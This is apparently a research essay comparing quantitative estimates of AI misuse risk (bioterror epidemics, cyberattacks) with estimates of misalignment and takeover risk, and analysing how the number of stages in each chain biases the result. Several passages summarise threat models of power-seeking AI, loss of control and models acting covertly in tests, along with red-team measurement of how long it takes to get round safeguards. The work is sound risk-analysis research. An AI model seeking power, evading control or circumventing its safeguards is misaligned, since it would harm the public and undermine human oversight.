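In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a whole outcome directly. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. When the experts supposed that language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%.

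If we treat the two medians as one person's forecast, the total risk with these capabilities is 1.5% a year, and the added risk is 1.2 percentage points. Someone planning hospital capacity needs the total, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs the added risk. Both figures are yearly, whereas Carlsmith's estimate covers the whole period to 2070. If AI added 1.2 percentage points every year for ten years, the chance of at least one extra epidemic would be about 11%.

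Estimating the risk that AI adds can take fewer judgements than estimating the total risk, if there is a base rate. An analyst who knows roughly how much damage a kind of attack does each year only has to judge how much AI would multiply it. Without a base rate, she has to estimate everything that leads to the attack.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, calculate added risk by subtraction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some threshold. Theirs concerns novices who might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm, and its central formula is

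added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the AI − chance without it).

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they work, and safeguards lower it by taking up some of that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten novices a year each spend 40 weeks on an attack. Each has a 0.6% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with an AI system that answers every question. If getting around the safeguards takes 30 of the 40 weeks, each novice gets only as far as they would in ten weeks with unrestricted AI, which gives, say, a 1% chance.

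Ten attempts a year give 0.06 expected successes without AI, 0.5 with unrestricted AI and 0.1 with safeguarded AI. The safeguarded system adds 0.04 successes a year, and the unrestricted one would add 0.44. Multiplying these increases by the damage per success gives the expected additional harm. The full model averages over all attackers because they differ in how long they are willing to work.

This calculation has very few stages. Experts estimate the chance of success as a single curve that rises with time, without listing the obstacles an attacker must overcome. Clymer and colleagues address other routes to harm separately in the safety case, by claiming that the AI system can push risk above the threshold only through the one pathway they model. They support this claim with expert assessment, so an analyst who uses the method could still miss a route.

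Subtraction also makes the added risk sensitive to small errors. If the chance of success without AI were 0.8% instead of 0.6%, the safeguarded system would add 0.02 successes a year, half as many as before, while the total would still be 0.1. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### Six factors and three groups of people

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses a longer chain to estimate the yearly chance that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It builds on several earlier frameworks, including Sandberg and Nelson's (2020).

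The model multiplies six factors, five for the probability of an epidemic and one for the number of deaths if it happens. Righetti estimates the factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else, then adds the results for the three groups. The model therefore splits the risk conjunctively within each group and disjunctively across groups.

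Righetti then imagines an AI system that raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and also helps with planning. Arrows in the table show which factors change.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
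| Could carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Expected attacks per 1,000 years** | **6.0 → 12** | **1.6 → 34** | **0.5 → 10** |

The three groups together account for about 8 attacks per 1,000 years without the AI system and 57 with it. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly risk is about 0.16% without the system and 1.1% with it. His own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he ran simulations that drew each factor from a range of values. The system thus adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk, for a total of about 1%.

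Nearly half of the added risk comes from one judgement about motivation. Righetti doubled the estimated share of science graduates and others who would attempt an attack, because people who hear that AI makes success much more likely may be more willing to try. Without this doubling, the risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. An estimate based only on how AI changes people's abilities would have left out this increase.

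The split into groups also limits how much one improvement can raise the total. If AI made science graduates five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, attacks by that group would increase fivefold, but the total would increase by a factor of only 1.8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a similar figure, which forecasters reached by direct judgement. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times better at laboratory tasks.

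Righetti's six factors also contain smaller ones. He estimates the number of biology PhDs by multiplying 2,600 new American doctorates a year by the equivalent of 16 years of graduates, a 60% share with enough money, and 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 90,000, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after checking private sources. For the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, he multiplies 40% × 50% × 80% to get 16%, but uses 20%. Written out in full, the five factors that determine the probability become ten. Raising 100,000 to 150,000 and 16% to 20% nearly doubles the biology PhDs' contribution.

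The reported number of stages can therefore be misleading. Someone could count five stages in this estimate, or ten if she includes the calculations behind each factor.

### Up to fourteen steps in a cyberattack

The longest chains are in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. This project, led by the organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, the expected yearly loss is

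number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Small increases in each factor can multiply into a large increase in risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000. The expected annual loss is $4 million. If AI raises these numbers to 120 groups, six attempts, 5% and $220,000, the expected loss nearly doubles to $7.9 million. The added risk is $3.9 million, although no single factor rose by more than a quarter.

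Murray and colleagues split the chance of success further, using a standard list of 14 attacker tactics. A model could therefore have up to 14 steps as well as the three other factors. Attackers may have several techniques for a step. If they can try two independent techniques, with 30% and 40% chances of working, the step has a 58% chance of success, because it fails only if both techniques fail.

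Murray and colleagues took some care to avoid the faults Yudkowsky described. They include a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, which should leave few steps that attackers can skip. They sometimes set a step's probability of success to 100% when other steps already account for its difficulty, to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. They also avoid splitting steps that are very likely to succeed. But they leave out alternative paths through an attack, and tactics that help an attacker without being necessary.

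Murray and colleagues' handling of conditional probabilities is less reassuring. They ask experts to judge each step given success at the previous one, whereas the chain rule requires success at all the earlier steps. The two are equivalent if an attacker must pass every earlier step to reach the next, as they assume. But an expert who thinks only about the previous step may not adjust the estimate enough for success at the others.

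The earlier example with an easy and a hard world shows how much this could matter. Someone who knows only that the previous stage happened should give the next one 75%, however many stages came before. Using 60% for the first of the six stages and 75% for the other five gives 14%. That is well above the 4.7% from ignoring earlier stages altogether, but only about half the correct 26.6%. The experts also know how capable the AI system is, which should account for some of what the stages have in common.

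### Which numbers come from data

Misuse estimates rest partly on measurements because crime, terrorism and epidemics have happened before. The measurements don't cover every stage equally well.

Righetti considers the evidence strongest at the two ends of the chain, where national statistics count people with science degrees and historical epidemics give a range of death tolls. Much in between depends on judgement. To estimate the share of science graduates who would try an attack, he compared several reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to serve as a guide. He got about 0.01 attempts per million people a year from known cases of related terrorism and 0.1 from a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents. He chose 0.03, roughly the geometric mean.

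If the true figure for every group were at either end of a similar tenfold range, the total would be about three times higher or lower. Adding or removing a 50% stage would only halve or double it. So the uncertainty in this estimate probably comes mainly from the value of one factor rather than the number of factors.

The pull toward the middle would make a factor this small far too high. The invented judge with a multiplier of 0.7 would turn Righetti's 0.3 attempts per million biology PhDs into 27 per million, about 90 times his figure. This increase would more than outweigh any reduction in the chain's more likely stages. Righetti found some forecasters' answers to this question unreasonably high, although he suspected they had misread it. He based his own estimate on past events, which protects it from this kind of error, provided the events are good comparisons.

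For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues took the baseline from threat reports, case studies and government data, and one expert reviewed each risk model. Records of failed attacks are scarce, so the success rates for individual steps often depend on judgement. The estimates of AI's effect depend almost entirely on judgement. No data connects an AI model's score on a security test to the number of businesses criminals will steal from, so experts had to guess the connection.

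For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine experts each made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

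The two methods therefore disagreed mainly about the factors outside the chain of steps. This fits Righetti's estimate, where the number of people who would try matters more than most later stages. Neither result shows that the steps are accurate, since people and language models could make the same errors.

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success are mostly expert judgements too, but the effect of safeguards comes from an experiment. The developer hires a red team to attack the system and records how long it takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. This measures one part of the calculation quite directly, as long as the red team is at least as skilled as the novices it stands in for.

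Laboratory trials could likewise replace judgement with measurement at one stage. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Their estimates also moved notably closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts at the same time as the results, so this could reflect better information or conformity.

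### Combining the judgements of several people

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own ranges for each factor. After seeing the total these ranges implied, they gave an "all things considered" estimate that could differ from it. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%. Several reviewers moved away from the model's answer, but Righetti thought it was a good approximation of their views overall.

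As in the surveys on Carlsmith's premises, the reviewers saw the product before giving a direct estimate. They had also read Righetti's draft, which included his reasoning.

The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel had not seen Righetti's estimates, so its direct estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are a more independent comparison. They are up to three times as high as the reviewers' medians and up to twice as high as Righetti's figures. The panel considered any human-caused epidemic, not only attacks by individuals, which should raise its estimates. Its threshold for deaths was also ten times as high, which should lower them. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Righetti used the panel's answers about separate factors as one of his sources. Still, it gives no sign that multiplying his factors made his estimates far too low.

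Murray and colleagues' simulations take all the factors from one expert at a time, unlike Froolow's simulations of Carlsmith's premises. If an expert expects AI to help attackers at every step, the result preserves that pattern.

Righetti reports about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. That figure is the median of his simulations, but an expected number should be the mean, which gives more weight to rare, very deadly epidemics. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, as quantities that come from multiplication often do, the mean is about four times the median. Using the mean would then raise the estimate to roughly 8,000 deaths a year without changing any stage.

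### How stage errors affect the added risk

Some errors matter less when an analyst wants to know how many times AI multiplies a risk. If she sets each of six stage probabilities 10% too low, both with and without AI, she roughly halves both totals but still gets their ratio right. An estimate that "AI makes this seven times as likely" can therefore be accurate even when the estimated increase in percentage points is only about half the correct value.

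Splitting an attack into more steps can also make AI's effect look larger. Suppose an expert tends to say that AI makes any step 20% more likely to succeed, for instance by raising its probability from 50% to 60%. Those estimates imply that AI makes a two-step attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed and a ten-step attack 6.2 times as likely. Habitually moderate estimates of AI's help could therefore exaggerate the increase in misuse risk, even while habitually moderate probabilities for each step make the total too low.

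In two of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, espionage by top-level state attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, the language model's estimates instead implied that AI available in 2025 lowered the risk. Its stated reasons were that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues point out that small decreases in several factors had a large combined effect.

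They also saved time by not asking how AI would affect steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. This omits little for any one step, since AI could make success at most 1.18 times as likely. But with four steps at 85%, success at all four could become 1.9 times as likely, and the estimate would leave out all of that increase.

Safety cases have a different bias because they are meant to show that risk is below a limit. Clymer and colleagues recommend conservative assumptions, which overstate the danger where the evidence is unclear. These overstatements also multiply. If an analyst sets each of four factors 50% too high, their product is about five times the correct value. Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly conservative evaluation can raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Their method is suitable for checking whether a risk stays under a threshold, but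 comparing its result with a best guess about misalignment will make misuse look too likely.

Starting from a base rate doesn't work for attacks that have never happened, because the baseline has no attackers or attempts, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that analysts would have to choose absolute numbers for such attacks, which is a different kind of problem. They add that threats nobody has yet imagined would need another method. Misuse estimates therefore rely more on judgement and less on data when AI makes a new kind of catastrophe possible than when it increases a familiar crime.

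## Whether misalignment is split more finely than misuse

Murray and colleagues split cyberattacks more finely than Carlsmith split misalignment, while Bentham's Bulldog split misalignment more finely than misuse. Finding out which pattern is more common requires counting the stages in many estimates, and the result depends partly on how a stage is defined.

### Counting stages and routes

The counts below follow these rules:

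- A stage is a factor that the author estimates separately and multiplies into the result. A factor that the author simply sets to 100% doesn't count.
- A direct estimate counts as one stage.
- Factors for damage, such as deaths per attack, don't count, because they don't affect whether the event happens.
- Calculations inside a factor don't count, so Righetti's model has five stages rather than ten.
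- Routes are alternatives that the author estimates separately and then adds together.

Some stages are nearly certain or close to true by definition. Carlsmith assigns 95% to his sixth premise, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who defined the catastrophe as disempowerment wouldn't need this premise, and dropping it raises Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) instead assumed that losing control to a superintelligent AI isn't catastrophic in itself, so their model adds the condition that the AI does something terrible.

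If we drop every stage with a probability of 90% or more, the count also depends on the forecaster's opinions. Soares answered the same six questions as Carlsmith, but five of his answers were 90% or higher, so only one of his stages would count. Those five answers still lower his total from 85% to 69%. The full count is therefore a better measure of how many chances a forecaster had to hedge. The table gives it first, with the shorter count in brackets where the two differ.

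The table includes three works not discussed earlier. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) estimated the risk from a superintelligent AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, covers misalignment and other AI catastrophes. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys threats to humanity's long-term future.

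| Estimate | Scenario | Stages | Routes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment** | | | | |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | 6 (5) | 1 | 5.1% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 5 (4) | 1 | 2.6% |
| Baum and colleagues | Superintelligent AI causes a global catastrophe, given that someone builds an AI able to improve itself | 3 (2) | 1 | 25% |
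| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 3 | 16 | 5.7% |
| Ord (2020) | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| **Misuse and related risks** | | | | |
| Murray and colleagues (2025) | Nine kinds of cyberattack | Up to 16 | 1 for each kind | Yearly losses |
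| Righetti (2025) | A few people use AI to start an epidemic that kills 10,000 | 5 | 3 | About 1% a year |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | AI causes an existential catastrophe in other ways, given AGI by 2070 | 3 | 16 | 6.0% |
| Clymer and colleagues (2025) | Novices use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm | 2 | 1 | Illustration only |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2025) | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, given stronger AI | 1 | 1 | 1.5% a year |
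| Bentham's Bulldog | AI causes extinction or disempowerment in other ways | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| Ord (2020) | Engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 | 1 | 3.3% |

The median is three stages for misalignment and two for misuse, and using the shorter counts changes neither median. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the difference means very little. For example, Murray and colleagues have one row in the table, but counting their nine kinds of attack separately could raise the misuse median to as many as 16 stages. None of the works in the table counts stages across the published literature, and perhaps nobody has done so systematically.

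Analysts also have no agreed standard for how finely to split a scenario. Baum and colleagues thought models in 2017 were still so simple that more detail was better, although too much would burden the experts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list the right level of detail as an open question. Many of the 22 experts at their workshop doubted that the available data justified more complex models, which can look more accurate than they are.

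Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model with five factors has ten pairs of factors that could be related, while a model with ten has 45. A model with 16 has 120. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Failing to update on earlier stages could therefore distort a long cyberattack model more than it would distort Carlsmith's six-premise model.

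The rows also describe very different outcomes. Carlsmith's six stages look excessive beside the Bulldog's single 8% estimate for misuse, but normal beside Righetti's five. Neither pairing compares the risks fairly, since Righetti estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic that would leave almost everyone alive. Estimates of both risks by the same author are better evidence.

### Authors who estimated both risks

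Ord's personal estimates were one in ten for unaligned AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant only to show the order of magnitude. Because he gave a single figure for each risk, uneven splitting can't explain the threefold difference. The pull toward the middle may even have made it smaller, since the invented judge with her multiplier of 0.7 would report a true risk of 4.2% as 10% and one of 0.8% as 3.3%. But engineered pandemics are only a rough stand-in for AI misuse, because people could cause such a pandemic without AI and could misuse AI in other ways.

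*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* splits both risks in the same way. The essay assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and uses public forecasts to estimate a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. It then divides these catastrophes using four questions:

- Is competition between AI developers intense or mild?
- Do AI capabilities rise quickly or slowly?
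- Does one system dominate, or do several?
- Are the systems aligned?

The answers define 16 kinds of world. For each one, the essay estimates what share of catastrophes would come from loss of control over AI. It also estimates what share of those catastrophes, and what share of the others, humanity would never recover from.

| | Loss of control | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-related catastrophes | 35% | 65% |
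| Of those, share that are unrecoverable | 63% | 35% |
| Existential risk, given AGI by 2070 | 5.7% | 6.0% |

Each path through this tree contains seven probabilities, one more than Carlsmith's chain. The probability of a world with intense competition (60%), slowly rising capabilities (50%), several dominant systems (70%) and misaligned AI (65%) is 14%. But the essay adds up the probabilities of all 16 kinds of world, which together cover every possibility. Someone who answered 50% to all four questions would give each world a 1 in 16 chance, and the total would still be 100%. Soares's argument that middling answers drive a total toward 1 in 2ⁿ therefore doesn't apply to these four questions.

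The essay first takes a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and divides it by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, which gives 26%. This assumes, questionably, that no such catastrophe can happen without AGI by 2070. If one can, 26% is too high. But the figure applies equally to loss of control and to other causes, so correcting it would not change their ratio.

Errors in the later steps could change the ratio. The essay's estimates of the chance that a catastrophe from other causes is unrecoverable are all at least 20%, on the grounds that AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war would be quite devastating. If the right average were 10% instead of 35%, the risk from other causes would be 1.7%, less than a third of the risk from loss of control. A tendency to choose probabilities near the middle could produce this error, since it raises low probabilities. Using the same number of stages makes the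 comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the two risks are equal. The other causes also include more than misuse, because AI could make a nuclear war more likely without anyone intending to cause harm with it.

Ord thus rated unaligned AI three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as engineered pandemics. The 2023 essay rated the two kinds of risk almost equally likely, while the Bulldog rated other AI catastrophes three times as likely as misalignment. Only the Bulldog used different formats for the two risks, and his ranking is the one that splitting misalignment more finely would tend to produce. But this is very weak evidence that the format caused his ranking, because there are only three sources and they also differ in their views about AI and their definitions of the second risk.

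Large forecasting panels haven't settled the question either. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a median superforecaster estimate of 0.38% for AI-induced extinction by 2100, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This single figure covers all AI-caused extinction, so it can't show how the forecasters would have compared misalignment with misuse.

### Company safety frameworks

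AI companies generally don't estimate the probability of a catastrophe in their safety frameworks. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they set thresholds for what their models can do, assign safeguards to each threshold, and test the models against the thresholds. Jackson and colleagues note that these thresholds are mostly qualitative. For example, a company might set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon without defining how much help is meaningful.

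Tests of this kind show whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, but not how likely people are to use it for harm. In Righetti's model, such a test would mainly help estimate the share of people who could do the laboratory work, not the share who would try.

A company might also report the two risks in different formats, using a capability threshold for misuse and an overall rating such as "low" for misalignment. A model could cross the threshold for biological weapons even if very few people would ever attempt an attack, while "low" could mean one in a thousand or one in twenty. Readers might assume that misuse was the greater danger because it had crossed a threshold. Matching the number of stages couldn't correct this impression, because no one would have multiplied any. The company would have to estimate the chance of harm for both risks.

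Regulation may push companies in that direction. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. But the code doesn't define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

### Misalignment models with many routes

Not every misalignment model is a simple chain. Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree, in which AND gates mark conjunctive splits and OR gates mark disjunctive ones. Near the top of their tree, an AND gate joins six conditions:

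- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Someone builds an AI that can start this process.
- People fail to contain it.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- The AI doesn't adopt safe goals by itself.
- Nobody deters it from acting unsafely.

At this level, Barrett and Baum's model looks much like Carlsmith's, but many of its conditions can be met in several ways. The tree includes seven ways to build the first self-improving AI, one of which is to copy a human brain in software, which requires three steps. It also includes three approaches to giving the AI safe goals, each of which can fail in five ways during either of two periods, giving 30 combinations. Any one of an approach's ten possible failures is enough to make it fail. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the approach fails about 40% of the time.

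Barrett and Baum were sometimes unsure whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate, and they marked two gates "AND/OR?". This choice can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose each of four safety measures has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that the AI's goals become unsafe is 6% if all four must fail (an AND gate), but 94% if one failure is enough (an OR gate). An analyst who doesn't know which gate is right could average the two results, weighted by the probability of each gate. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about a similar question, whether survival needs several things to go right.

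Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. When they and Yampolskiy later assigned some, they used only the six conditions at the top of the tree, so their published estimate leaves out the alternatives lower down. They set three of the six probabilities to 100% and based the other three on a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two long-standing writers on superintelligence.

Bostrom thinks an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects it to reveal those goals before then. Bostrom also thinks it is very hard to give an AI human values, and that an AI would try to keep the goals it has. Goertzel is more optimistic about teaching it human values and suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values. The table shows how Baum and colleagues turned these arguments into numbers. The last column gives the weight they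 put on Bostrom's position, and the rest went to Goertzel's.

| Stage | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI doesn't give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| **Product** | **51%** | **10%** | |

Averaging the positions at each stage with these weights gives 51%, 55% and 91%, and multiplying those gives about 25%. Baum and colleagues stressed that they made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration. They also thought 25% was probably too high, because it isn't certain that anyone will build a self-improving AI. If that stage had a 50% chance instead of 100%, the total would be about 13%.

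Averaging the probabilities at each stage before multiplying them lowers the total here, as it can with a panel's answers. Giving Bostrom and Goertzel equal weight at every stage produces 26%, while averaging their two products gives 31%.

More recent work on loss of control also looks for alternative ways to fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering that examines how the people or systems in charge of a process can lose control of it. They might give the wrong command because AI has developed faster than regulation, or give the right command too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds cases in which a correct command never takes effect, or takes effect without producing the expected response. To estimate the total risk from such a list, an analyst would mostly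 add probabilities (allowing for overlap) rather than multiply them.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) takes a more direct approach, reporting tests of 13 AI models in contained scenarios, including some in which models compete or act covertly. Each model's loss-of-control risk score correlated strongly with how often it failed across the scenarios (r = 0.84). Measuring a failure rate doesn't require splitting the scenario into stages. But to estimate the risk of a real catastrophe, an analyst would still have to judge whether similar failures would happen outside the tests and whether people would stop them in time.

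These models are evidence that people don't always treat misalignment as one long chain. However, most of the numerical misalignment estimates in the table follow a single route, and Jackson and colleagues describe most analysis of catastrophic AI risk as qualitative. Someone calculating a total can easily leave out routes that appear in a diagram.

### Reasons to split the two risks differently

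If analysts do split misalignment more finely, one good reason may be that misuse has more precedents. Lohn points out that cyber intrusions are common enough to provide statistics, whereas existential risks from AI have no such history. Analysts can therefore use a base rate for attacks instead of estimating many of the stages separately.

Precedents can also add stages to misuse models. Murray and colleagues could take their steps from a standard list of attacker tactics, but Jackson and colleagues say that no equivalent list exists for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. So better data doesn't always make a risk easier to estimate in few stages.

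Weak evidence makes long chains less informative. Lohn gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Lohn calls these figures Belief and Plausibility, and recommends reporting both because a single probability doesn't show the gap between them.

We can apply the same idea to stages. Suppose the Belief for each stage is 30% and the Plausibility is 70%. If the evidence for each stage is independent, the Belief that two stages both happen is 9% and the Plausibility is 49%. For six stages, they are 0.07% and 12%, a ratio of about 160 to 1. Someone who gave each of the six stages 50% would report 1.6%, and that single figure would not show how little the evidence had settled. This problem affects misalignment more than familiar kinds of misuse, because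 less of the evidence about misalignment comes from past events.

Misalignment is also split into more stages because it needs more argument. Many readers doubt that an AI system would seek power at all, but few doubt that some people want to do harm. Carlsmith wrote that the way his premises divided up his main uncertainties felt roughly right to him. The three stages that Baum and colleagues estimated each match a point of disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel. Writers may therefore add stages where they expect objections, rather than to lower the overall probability.

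This is a good reason to explain each stage, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. Even a claim that everyone accepts can involve a very small probability. Nobody disputes that some people would attempt a biological attack, yet the share who would try in a given year is by far the smallest factor in Righetti's model. An analyst who leaves out this stage because the motive seems obvious may make misuse look much more likely than it is.

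Misalignment may also require more conditions than misuse, but part of the apparent difference comes from how severe the estimated outcomes are. Carlsmith estimated the risk of a permanent, worldwide catastrophe, whereas Righetti's chain ends with an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. To make the two comparable, Righetti would have to add the chance that such an epidemic grows into a global catastrophe and the chance that humanity never recovers. He would then have seven stages instead of five, one more than Carlsmith. Carlsmith left out scenarios in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and including them would add another route to his estimate rather than another stage.
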